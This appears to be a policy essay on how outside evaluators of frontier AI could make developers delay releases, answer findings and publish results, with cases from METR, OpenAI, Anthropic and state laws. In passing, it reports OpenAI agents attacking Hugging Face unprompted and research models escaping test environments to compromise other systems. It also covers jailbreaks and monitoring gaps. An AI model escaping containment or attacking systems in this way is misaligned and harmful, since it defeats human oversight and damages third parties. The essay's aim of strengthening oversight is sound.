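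Signatories to the Code of Practice also promise not to go ahead with a model whose systemic risks are unacceptable. But each company decides whether its own model's risks are acceptable, and an external evaluator's finding is not binding.

The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's transparency-focused law. The amended version, due to take effect in January 2027, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but leaves out the prohibition. Even under the original ban, the developer would have judged the risk before launch, and the state could have sued afterwards.

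### An evaluator's veto

A veto removes the need to define findings in advance. The developer cannot release the model until the evaluator consents, and the evaluator can refuse over a problem nobody foresaw. UK AISI could have used a veto when it kept finding new jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, even if no single jailbreak was serious enough to meet a written definition.

No publicly known agreement gives a private evaluator the power to delay a release. Anthropic's current safety policy gives vetoes over large advances in capabilities to senior executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but not to outside evaluators.

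The US government's action against Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 was the nearest thing to an outside veto, and it shows what can go wrong. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company received the order on 12 June, three days after launch. The order barred every foreign national from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic could comply only by switching both models off for all its customers.

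The government's letter gave no specific details of its concern. Anthropic understood that the concern involved a jailbreak, and had seen a demonstration in which the technique exposed a few minor, known software flaws. Anthropic said other public models could find the same flaws without a jailbreak. The government, UK AISI and several private groups had all helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch.

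Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and the government may have known more than it put in writing. But a developer that does not know why its model was stopped cannot easily work out how to get it released.

Unlike an ordinary hold on release, the order restricted internal use as well as sales, because it applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

An unpredictable veto discourages careful developers from signing. In the worked example, suppose the evaluator blocks one in five of the careful developer's sound models for ten weeks out of general unease. The developer's expected cost is 1 + (0.20 × 50) = 11, so it refuses to sign. A careless developer may accept a veto if it can choose an evaluator that is unlikely to use it. It could also replace the evaluator after a refusal, limit what the evaluator sees, or release the model as an "update" or "preview" that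 the agreement doesn't cover. A veto is therefore worth little unless somebody other than the developer appoints the evaluator and decides what counts as a release.

### A hold the developer can override in public

The fourth design starts the same way as a hold that ends with a retest, but the developer can also release the model at any time if it first publishes the finding, its reasons for going ahead and the name of the executive who made the decision.

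This version suits a careful developer that faces a false alarm. If the developer can show that the evaluator made a mistake, it can release the model without waiting for a retest. It can also release the model if a hold turns out to be far more damaging than anyone expected. Outsiders also benefit from an override, because they learn that there was an adverse finding and that the developer knew about it. Under current agreements, a developer can often launch without the public learning either fact.

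The weakness is that a developer may lose too little by overriding a hold. In the worked example, a careless developer would refuse to sign only if it stood to lose more than 22.5 by breaking its promise. It may well lose less than that by overriding a hold, because a developer that follows the procedure has kept its word. It could write that it had "considered the finding carefully and judged the remaining risk acceptable", redact the evidence for security reasons and publish the statement on a day full of launch news. It would lose more if it had to publish its reasons a week before launch and the evaluator were free to reply. Customers and regulators could then compare the two accounts while there was still time to act.

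### When rivals do not stop

All four designs are open to the objection that a developer that delays release alone loses the market to a rival. If the rival is less careful, the public may be no safer, and the careful developer has less money and influence to improve the next model.

Anthropic accepted a version of this argument in February 2026. Since 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause training or hold back models if its safeguards fell behind their capabilities. Version 3.0 removed the commitment to do so unilaterally. Anthropic reasoned that if careful companies stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. It also wanted more flexibility, so the new approach depends on whether a company can make a strong argument that it has guarded against each risk, rather than on particular safeguards at particular levels of capability.

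Critics replied that many people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions. They also objected that Anthropic would judge the strength of its own argument, and doubted that outsiders would trust every other company to judge itself in the same way. The new policy also did not clearly settle the most likely case, in which Anthropic lacks a significant lead over a strong competitor with weaker safeguards. The critics presumed that Anthropic would carry on in that case.

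Anthropic's argument is strongest against an open-ended pause in training. Delaying the release of one finished model is less drastic, because the developer can continue its research and the delay usually lasts weeks. The harm from waiting also depends on how close competitors are. Amodei says leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a developer might survive a three-week delay but not a year-long pause.

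Anthropic's conduct supports this distinction. In November 2026, nine months after giving up its promise to pause, it disclosed that it had delayed the first main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. He said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

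The delay is better evidence of care than another statement of concern would have been, because it probably required some sacrifice. But no evaluator had told Anthropic to stop. It decided when to delay and for how long, and the public has only the company's account of why. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concluded that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when that hurts its own interests and sometimes does not. A duty to delay release is meant for the times when it does not.

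#### Amodei's plan to slow down together

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed a way round the problem of rivals and called on companies to slow the rate at which they make AI more capable. In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. He changed his mind because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used it well.

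The plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

Evaluators come first because companies will not slow down unless they can tell whether the others have too. A company's own reports are not enough to show this. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, points to Amodei's admission that Anthropic still chooses what its reports include and omit.

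Anthropic committed unilaterally only to the first step, which was to let evaluators monitor the company. The limits they would monitor for belong to the second step, and companies have not agreed on them. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Competition law is a likely obstacle, because rivals that agree to delay products may look like a cartel.

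The September plan is consistent with the February policy change because in both, Anthropic declined to promise that it would stop alone. But the plan also offers a way for developers to stop together, and the evaluators it calls for would be useful even if the later steps failed.

Other companies' support for the plan has so far committed them to little. The heads of several of the largest AI companies endorsed a slowdown within days, as Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. An executive risks almost nothing by endorsing a slowdown while rivals show no sign of starting one. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia then signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."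 Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, describe its commitments as voluntary.

Amodei has also argued that one company's good practice can spread without any agreement. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he asks new recruits who chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. If a delay obligation attracted talented staff, the hiring advantage would partly make up for the burden of delay, and rivals might copy the obligation.

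Mowshowitz liked the mechanism but doubted the strategy behind it. Candidates who want to work at Anthropic have a reason to cite whichever practice they think the company wants to hear about. A company that stays at the front to influence its rivals also encourages them to race. A delay obligation is unusually hard to spread by example, because the developer that adopts it first loses time to the companies it hopes will follow.

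### Promises that developers can withdraw

In February, Anthropic changed the policy that contained its promise to pause, without breaking the promise itself. That leaves unclear what outsiders could have learned from such a promise.

If a developer can cancel a delay obligation on the day it receives an adverse finding, only the prospect of embarrassment discourages it from doing so. In the worked example, losing a reputation worth 10 was not enough to deter a careless developer from signing. Outsiders therefore learn little more from a promise the developer can cancel at once than they do from access alone. A public cancellation just before a launch does serve as a warning, since it gives people reason to ask why. But a developer can avoid those questions by cancelling in a quiet period, before it has any finding to explain.

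Holden Karnofsky, who worked on Anthropic's new policy, disputed the idea that the company can revise its commitments whenever it likes. He had begun pushing for the change in February 2025, a year before it took effect, and described the process as laborious. He thought revisions should remain somewhat difficult, though less so than this one, and wanted people to judge each change on its merits instead of assuming that any loosening was bad.

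His account suggests that the old promise was firmer than it looked. But outsiders could not have relied on that, because they did not know how slow the process was and Anthropic had not promised to keep it slow. One critic suggested that if changes take a long time anyway, Anthropic could easily improve on this by committing to a procedure that is no slower than its usual one, but that outsiders know about and nobody can bypass.

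A notice period for cancellation would prevent a developer from escaping a duty to delay release as soon as it gets a bad result. Suppose a developer must announce any cancellation six months in advance, and repairs usually take ten weeks. A careless developer that cancels right after a bad result will still have to make the repairs before it can launch, because the duty lasts longer than the repairs take. The developer remains free to end the duty for future models. The notice period also needs protection, for example through a contract that a third party can enforce, because otherwise the developer could cancel it too.

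#### Promises that depend on rivals

A developer might instead promise to delay a model only if its main competitors accept the same duty. This promise can be more useful than an unconditional one that no careful developer would sign. Suppose a ten-week delay costs a developer 250 if rivals keep releasing models, because they take the market, but only 50 if they accept the same duty. The careful developer refuses an unconditional promise because its expected cost is 1 + (0.05 × 250) = 13.5 if rivals keep releasing. It signs a conditional promise because the expected cost is at most 3.5.

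Whether the promise also keeps out the careless developer depends on how likely rivals are to accept the duty. If they are certain to accept, the careless developer's expected loss from signing is 21. If the chance is only 10%, the loss falls to 3, and it can sign with little fear of having to wait, so signing is little evidence that a developer is careful. With these figures, the promise separates the two developers only if the chance is above 45%.

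Outsiders must also be able to check the condition. A promise to delay release "unless we lack a significant lead" lets the developer decide how large its lead is, and it will do so when it most wants to launch. A promise to delay "unless a named competitor has released a model without accepting the same hold" leaves much less room for interpretation. Amodei's statement that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely is even harder to check than the first promise, because it depends on the company's own beliefs.

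Conditional promises become more valuable when several developers make them to one another. If five companies each promise to hold back models after a defined finding, provided that the other four make the same promise, none is bound until all five have signed, so each can sign without the risk of waiting alone. A law could achieve the same result without needing every company to volunteer. In a November essay, Amodei proposes federal legislation that would include a speed limit and rules for pacing. Such a law would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of waiting, but it would not help outsiders tell careful developers from careless ones, since both would have to obey.

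Any such arrangement needs someone to check that each developer is really waiting, including with models that only its own staff use. METR is an obvious candidate because it now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. But its first assignment at OpenAI covers a single training run, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If a developer kept using a model it was holding back to build the next one, the evaluators most likely to notice might not be free to tell its rivals.

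## Requiring the developer to answer each finding

A developer that won't delay a launch for fear of falling behind rivals can still agree to a requirement that it answer every finding in writing by a deadline. It would remain free to release the model.

### How the duty works

The evaluator numbers its findings so that the developer cannot skip one unnoticed. Suppose finding 7 is that the developer's monitoring misses a fifth of the sessions in which its own staff use a new model. The agreement gives the developer 30 days to reply. The developer might accept the finding and promise that monitoring will cover every session by 1 March. Or it might reject the finding, arguing that the unmonitored sessions run on computers with no internet connection. If it accepts only part of the finding, it must explain why it left out the rest.

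The evaluator records whether the developer's reply addresses the finding and, in March, checks whether the monitoring covers every session. Outsiders benefit only if they can see the finding, the reply and the result of that check.

If the deadline for replies falls after the launch, the developer can release the model first and explain later. An agreement could instead require the replies before launch. This would also impose a short wait, but the developer would control its length because it could launch as soon as it had written the replies.

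### What outsiders learn from the replies

When a developer has no duty to answer a finding, its silence could mean that it fixed the problem quietly, rejected the finding for a good reason or ignored it. A promise to reply by a certain date removes this ambiguity. Anyone who knows about the finding can then see that a missing reply is a breach, even without understanding the technical issue.

A reply also commits the developer to a position that outsiders can check against later events. Suppose the developer replied that the unmonitored computers had no internet connection, and a model then used one of them to attack another company. Outsiders would know that the answer was wrong and that the developer had considered the risk. A developer that foresees this has a reason to check its facts before replying. In 2025, Anthropic corrected a reassuring answer about its training methods, but only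 after METR had asked for details.

Agreeing to the duty reveals little by itself about whether a developer is careful. In the worked example, a reputation for care was worth 10 and access cost 1. Suppose that writing the replies costs another 1. The careful developer's total cost is 2, even if a finding is a false alarm, because it can decline to act and give an honest reason. The careless developer also has these costs, but 40% of the time it faces an adverse finding that it would rather not fix. Suppose it then gives a false excuse, with a 50% chance that somebody exposes the excuse and ruins its reputation. This adds 0.40 × 0.50 × 10 = 2 to its expected cost. The total of 4 is still less than the 10 that the reputation is worth, so both developers agree to the duty.

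Outsiders can better judge how careful a developer is as its record of keeping promises grows. Suppose careful developers carry out 95% of the fixes they promise, careless ones carry out 70%, and evaluators check every fix. An outsider who initially thinks a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless should raise the probability that it is careful to 58% after one kept promise and to 82% after five. If the developer instead breaks its first promise, the probability should fall to 14%.

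The duty can also push a careless developer to make more repairs. Suppose that without the duty, there is a 20% chance that the public learns the developer ignored a finding. The expected loss from ignoring it is then 2, so the developer makes only repairs that cost less than 2. Under the duty, the 50% chance of exposure raises the expected loss to 5, so the developer makes repairs that cost up to 5. But a delay costs 50, so the developer would still rather invent an excuse than postpone a launch.

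### Replies that reveal nothing

A developer could answer every finding by writing that it takes the matter seriously and will keep improving its safeguards. No later event could prove this wrong, so outsiders would learn nothing from it. An agreement can guard against this by requiring the developer, in each reply, to name a specific change and a date or give a reason that somebody could check. The evaluator also needs the right to reject an empty reply and publicly record it as missing.

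A careless developer might avoid acting on findings by accepting all of them and setting deadlines so late that a newer model has replaced the one the evaluators tested. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra less than two months after the general release of GPT-5.6, so a repair due in six months could concern a model that few people still use. The agreement can prevent this by carrying each open finding over to the next model until an evaluator confirms that the developer has dealt with it.

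The public also can't learn what the developer plans to do if its replies go only to an evaluator who has signed a non-disclosure agreement. Some details have to stay private, such as how a working jailbreak operates. But publishing a general description of the finding, whether the developer accepted or declined it, and the date by which it will act usually won't help an attacker.

### OpenAI's replies on gpt-oss

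The closest known example from an AI company is the 2025 review of how OpenAI tested deliberately dangerous versions of gpt-oss in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists METR, SecureBio and Daniel Kang as outside reviewers of this method. They received an early draft of the research paper and unpublished details of the training data, and could question the paper's authors for an hour. OpenAI acted on half of their 22 recommendations.

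| Reviewers' label | Recommendations | Acted on | Not acted on | Public reasons for not acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High urgency | 12 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Other | 10 | 2 | 8 | None |
| Total | 22 | 11 | 11 | 3 |

OpenAI says it gave reasons for the rest, and METR confirms receiving them, but the public can read only three.

Those three are short but specific. One recommendation was to run every test several times and keep the best answer, which can reveal abilities that a single attempt misses. OpenAI declined because it had partly tried this elsewhere and expected limited further gains. Anyone can download gpt-oss and run the tests this way, so outsiders could check whether OpenAI was right. But OpenAI did not release the more dangerous versions, so a full check would also require repeating the training.

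OpenAI also declined to drop ProtocolQA, a test of spotting mistakes in laboratory procedures, from its criteria for dangerous capability. It argued that the test provided a unique safety signal. But keeping the test may have made it harder for a model to count as dangerous. METR (2025) pointed out in its account of the review that OpenAI's earlier o3 model had beaten expert scores on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. If a model must beat the experts on every test before OpenAI classes its capability as "High", one difficult test can keep it below that level.

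Readers cannot tell whether the rule works this way, because OpenAI has not published clear criteria. METR had asked for them in one of its six high-urgency recommendations. OpenAI listed the request as implemented, but METR counted it as only partially addressed. When METR raised it again, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or the procedure for registering them.

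The two organizations also count differently. OpenAI reported that it had incorporated 9 of METR's 17 recommendations, while METR's table shows 8. The disputed request for criteria may explain the difference, but readers cannot be sure, because METR describes only its most urgent recommendations in full, and OpenAI's list has ten entries for the eleven it acted on and does not state who proposed each. If the reviewers had numbered their recommendations and OpenAI had answered by number, anyone could have seen where the two counts differ.

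METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account, and OpenAI asked it to remove one passage. The passage discussed how OpenAI followed up on the request for criteria, and it referred to differences between the published paper and an earlier draft. OpenAI considers the content of drafts confidential. METR kept its conclusions, but its published account omits some of the evidence about the reply it found least satisfactory.

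OpenAI also decided what the reviewers could recommend. Recommendations had to concern further tests or better ways of drawing out dangerous abilities, bear on catastrophic risk, and be achievable within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model, so OpenAI never had to answer a finding that it should not, which would have been the hardest kind to accept.

At least one change that OpenAI made on an outside recommendation put its own conclusion at risk. METR recommended training the model on biology data more like ProtocolQA, and OpenAI added laboratory procedures containing deliberate errors. The model was furthest from expert level in this area, and if the extra training had closed the gap, OpenAI would have found the release harder to justify. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that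 the model still fell short, and the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. OpenAI deserves more credit for this change than for clarifying the wording of its paper.

The review still differs from a required response because OpenAI had not publicly promised beforehand to answer every recommendation. It could decide how much to explain after seeing the recommendations.

### State laws on disclosure and audits

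California's main law on frontier developers does not require them to answer evaluators' findings. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a report with each new frontier model. The report must summarize the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved." If an outside test formed part of those assessments, the developer may have to summarize the test's result, but it does not have to respond to the evaluator's criticisms.

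SB 53 could still make a voluntary promise harder to break. Large developers must comply with their own published safety frameworks, so a developer that promised in its framework to answer each finding would be legally required to do so until it changed the framework. It would have to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

The law also bars materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A developer that gives a false reason for declining to act on a finding could therefore face a penalty as well as embarrassment. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

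A 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described amendments to SB 53 that would have required annual outside audits from 2030 to check whether developers followed their own safety protocols. The final law does not require these audits.

California enacted two more laws on AI audits on 9 September 2026, and neither obliges a developer to answer the auditor:

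- AB 1405 sets up a public register of AI auditors and rules for their work from 2029. For each deficiency, the auditor must describe measures that would reasonably address it, where appropriate, according to the bill text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The company receives the report but has no duty under the law to accept the suggestions or explain why it rejects them.
- SB 813 lets the state designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) specifies that no developer has to hire one or undergo an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court may treat a past audit as relevant evidence, but by then the harm has happened.

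An earlier draft of SB 813 came closer to requiring developers to respond to findings. According to an excerpt presented by the reading group AI Among Humans, it would have required the verification organizations to report which remedies they had prescribed and whether developers had complied. Those reports would have exposed promises that developers failed to keep. The enacted version omits this requirement. BSA, a software industry association, welcomed late amendments confirming that audits were optional.

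California may still add to these rules. That same month, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans (LAist, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

Of the three states with such laws, Illinois, California and New York, only Illinois requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits begin in 2028. Auditors must explain each failure to comply with the law and recommend improvements, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Skadden mentions no duty to reply to the recommendations, and an earlier text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, contains none.

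The Illinois audits could still help enforce a required response. Under that earlier text, developers must comply with their own safety frameworks, and an auditor checks whether they have. If a developer promised in its framework to answer every finding within 30 days, an outside auditor with access to unredacted documents would check each year whether it had done so.

### How compulsory replies work in other fields

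#### Transport accidents

The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but cannot force anyone to adopt its recommendations. Under 49 U.S.C. 1135, the Secretary of Transportation has 90 days to answer each recommendation the board sends to the department. The answer must state whether the department intends to adopt the recommendation in full, in part or not at all, with a timetable for anything it will adopt and detailed reasons for anything it refuses. The board makes the replies public, grades them as acceptable or unacceptable, and keeps a recommendation open until the board is satisfied or gives up.

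By the board's own count, more than 80% of its recommendations have led to action that it considers acceptable. The duty to reply cannot fully explain this rate, because the figure includes recommendations to manufacturers, railways and others whom the statute does not cover, and many recommendations follow fatal crashes that the public already knows about.

The figure also includes some very slow successes. After a crash in Connecticut in 1969, the board began recommending systems that automatically stop trains before they collide. Decades of replies to the board were not enough to get the systems installed without a law. Congress ordered railways to install them in 2008, and the railways finished doing so on the required lines in 2020.

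#### Coroners' reports

Coroners in England and Wales investigate deaths that may have been violent, unnatural or unexplained. If a coroner believes a person or organization could act to prevent similar deaths, the coroner must send them a report. The recipient has 56 days to describe what it has done or will do, with a timetable, or to explain why it proposes no action. The duty to respond covers private companies as well as public bodies, and a private company is a closer parallel to an AI developer than the American transport department is.

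Compliance appears to be much weaker. Researchers at King's College London studied coroners' reports on maternal deaths and found published responses to fewer than half of them. Some replies may not have been posted on the public website, and the study covered only a small share of all reports. But the coroner cannot make a recipient act, and recipients face no specific penalty for failing to reply. The Chief Coroner has since begun publishing a list of those who do not respond.

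If hospitals miss a legal deadline to reply after a death, a developer may well miss a contractual one after a test. A missing reply is embarrassing only if somebody keeps a list and people read it. Fewer than ten companies build the most capable models, so journalists and evaluators could track their replies much more easily than those of thousands of hospitals, care homes and firms.

#### Drug approvals

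The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often asks committees of outside experts whether it should approve a drug. The experts usually discuss the evidence and vote in public, but the agency can reject their advice. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019) examined meetings from 2008 to 2015 and found that the agency disagreed with 22% of the recommendations. In about three-quarters of those cases, the agency was more restrictive than the committee.

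Daval and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making on Prescription Drugs*, found that the FDA later approved about a third of the new drugs that its advisory committees had voted against between 2010 and 2021. A company may have supplied better evidence after the vote, so an approval does not necessarily show that the agency ignored its advisers.

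These figures are a poor guide to how often AI developers would follow advice. The FDA doesn't sell the drugs it approves, and its officials can expect blame if one turns out to be dangerous. A developer earns money by releasing its model, so it has more reason than the FDA to overrule a warning and less reason to be stricter than its advisers. But developers could copy the FDA's practice of having experts vote before the agency decides, which lets everyone see when it overrules them.

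#### Copying these duties in a contract

An access agreement between a developer and an evaluator could, without any change in the law, require the developer to answer each finding by a deadline, with a timetable for any action and reasons for any refusal. The deadlines would have to be much shorter than 56 or 90 days, because replies about a launch would be needed within days.

The independence of the people who keep the record would be harder to copy. The transport board can publish an unsatisfactory answer without the department's permission, and the department cannot exclude the board from the next investigation. METR's tally of OpenAI's replies on gpt-oss is the nearest equivalent in AI, but METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish it and relies on OpenAI for access to the next model.

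## Publishing the findings and the developer's rebuttal

A developer's written reply to a finding helps outsiders only if they can read the finding too. Publishing findings also gives a careless developer a reason to fear testing, because customers, investors and legislators can react to a bad result once they know about it.

In the worked example, a reputation for care was worth 10 to a developer, and giving evaluators access cost it 1. The careless developer received an adverse finding 40% of the time, and the careful one received a false alarm 5% of the time. Suppose evaluators publish every finding, and a developer that launches despite an adverse one loses 30 through lost customers and stricter regulation. The careless developer's expected cost of agreeing to the tests is 1 + (0.40 × 30) = 13, which is more than the reputation is worth, so it refuses. The careful developer's is 1 + (0.05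 × 30) = 2.5, so it agrees. Publication therefore separates the two developers even if neither promises to delay a launch. If developers can keep findings secret, the careless developer's cost falls to 1 and it agrees as well.

### When silence counts as bad news

A developer would sometimes publish even poor results voluntarily. Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), studied sellers who know more about their products than buyers do. A seller in these models can stay silent but cannot lie, because buyers can check whatever it tells them.

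Suppose evaluators test four developers' models and give them safety scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80, where higher is better. Outsiders know the four scores but not which developer got which, and they trust each developer according to the score they expect it to have. If no developer reveals its score, outsiders expect each to have scored 50.

The developer that scored 80 does better by publishing. The other three then average 40, so the developer with 60 publishes too. The remaining two average 30, so the developer with 40 also publishes its poor score to keep outsiders from assuming a worse one. Only the developer with 20 stays silent, and outsiders can work out its score anyway.

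Sellers in Milgrom's model may also be vague, as long as they tell the truth. If a developer announces only that it scored "more than 30", outsiders should assume it scored 40, because a developer that scored 60 or 80 would have been more precise.

If AI testing worked like this, evaluators would hardly need a right to publish. But the argument holds only if outsiders know the tests took place and can check the results, and if publishing reveals nothing else the developer wants to keep secret.

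#### Tests that outsiders do not know about

Now suppose each developer has only a 50% chance of having been tested, and outsiders cannot tell whether it was. The developers with 60 and 80 still publish. Many of the silent developers are untested, with an expected score of 50, and the rest are withholding a 40 or a 20. Outsiders therefore expect a silent developer to score about 43, so a developer that scored 40 now does better by staying silent.

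Confidentiality terms can create this uncertainty, especially if they stop an evaluator from revealing what it agreed to. Outsiders may also be unaware of events inside a company. Thorsten Holz's *Who checks what AI can do?* (*Science*, 2026) discusses recent cases in which research models at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got out of their test environments and compromised other organizations' systems. Holz credits the companies for reporting this, but points out that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified it. If a fourth company had kept a similar incident quiet, outsiders could not have distinguished it from a company with nothing to report.

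#### Results that contain secrets

Publishing can also help competitors. Suppose all four developers have been tested again, and that publishing would reveal methods worth 15 points to the developer. The developer that scored 40 would be left with 25 if it published, but outsiders would credit it with 30 if it did not, so it stays silent. If the methods are worth 25 points, the developer that scored 60 stays silent too. Outsiders then expect a score of 40 from any silent developer, which underrates the one that scored 60 and overrates the one that scored 20.

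A right to redact lets the developer decide whether each piece of evidence is published. A careful developer may remove a passage to protect a valuable method, but a careless one may remove it because it is embarrassing and give the same reason.

Redaction also makes results harder to check, because readers may see the evaluator's conclusion without the evidence for it.

### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

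METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the best example of these problems. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks from 12 August. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that they held about fifteen interviews with staff and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that Anthropic could turn down individual requests and that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

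Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate applied to "well-specified" tasks, whose results a computer can grade. The team would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. METR estimated that the index had been rising at 1.9 times its earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But the interval covers only uncertainty about each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

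METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It was much less sure of its guess that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR also found no bottleneck holding back progress. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, but Anthropic's researchers saw signs that it might soon be able to.

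#### What Anthropic had told the public in August

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." METR also read the private version, which was less definite. Brinsa reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

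METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Overall, METR thought the public report understated the acceleration.

The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to two and how uncertain the company was about it. Milgrom's reasoning would have given a suspicious reader grounds to think the estimate was only slightly below two. A company that wanted to reassure people and had an estimate of 1.3 would probably have said so, or at least said "less than 1.5".

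Anthropic's own safety policy also uses a factor of two to define dramatic acceleration. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the threshold is met if progress reaches twice the fastest rate that Anthropic sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Shortly before METR's report came out, Anthropic said in its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thought METR's evidence showed that Anthropic had already met it.

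#### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had said in October that its evaluators would share evidence as well as reasoned conclusions. Three weeks later, it redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redaction, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The table below combines these descriptions with what *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Cotra and Mowshowitz, 2026) pointed out was missing.

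| METR's conclusion | What the public can see | What Anthropic withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Models are improving about twice as fast | The index, including scores for some internal models | Most of the other key evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress |
| AI is probably the main cause | METR's estimate of about 80%, and some comments from staff | METR's main reasons for crediting AI |
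| Nothing is clearly about to slow progress | METR's statement that it found no bottleneck | Details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts |

Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." This reason is commercial, but it can also be about safety. If METR had published a method for speeding up AI research, every competitor could have used it, only weeks after Anthropic's chief executive had called on the industry to slow down. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, made both points and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

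The explanation is plausible, but readers cannot test it without seeing the material. They also cannot assume that the missing evidence is bad for Anthropic, because people disagree about which results would be bad. Evidence of very rapid progress would alarm someone worried about losing control of AI, but it might attract an investor, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares that month. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to combine it.

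Anthropic has not always redacted so much. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is a METR review published in October under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole text. Anthropic removed nothing from it. When METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI earlier in the year, it reported that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions. The November assessment covered how Anthropic improves its models, which is probably what competitors most want to know. The more useful the information an evaluator sees would be to competitors, the less of the resulting evidence the public may see.

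#### What readers can check for themselves

Readers can at least check whether METR's conclusion fits the public evidence. Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report, assumed that AI had doubled Anthropic's overall rate of progress. Training compute had not grown faster, so better research methods had to account for the whole increase. Cotra estimated that these improvements were arriving two to three times as fast as before.

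Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as their own labour. In a simple model where the two matter equally, making two to three times as many improvements requires labour to speed up by the square of that increase, or four to nine times. Further improvements also become harder to find, so Cotra suggested that labour might now need to speed up about ten times. In informal polls, Anthropic staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster.

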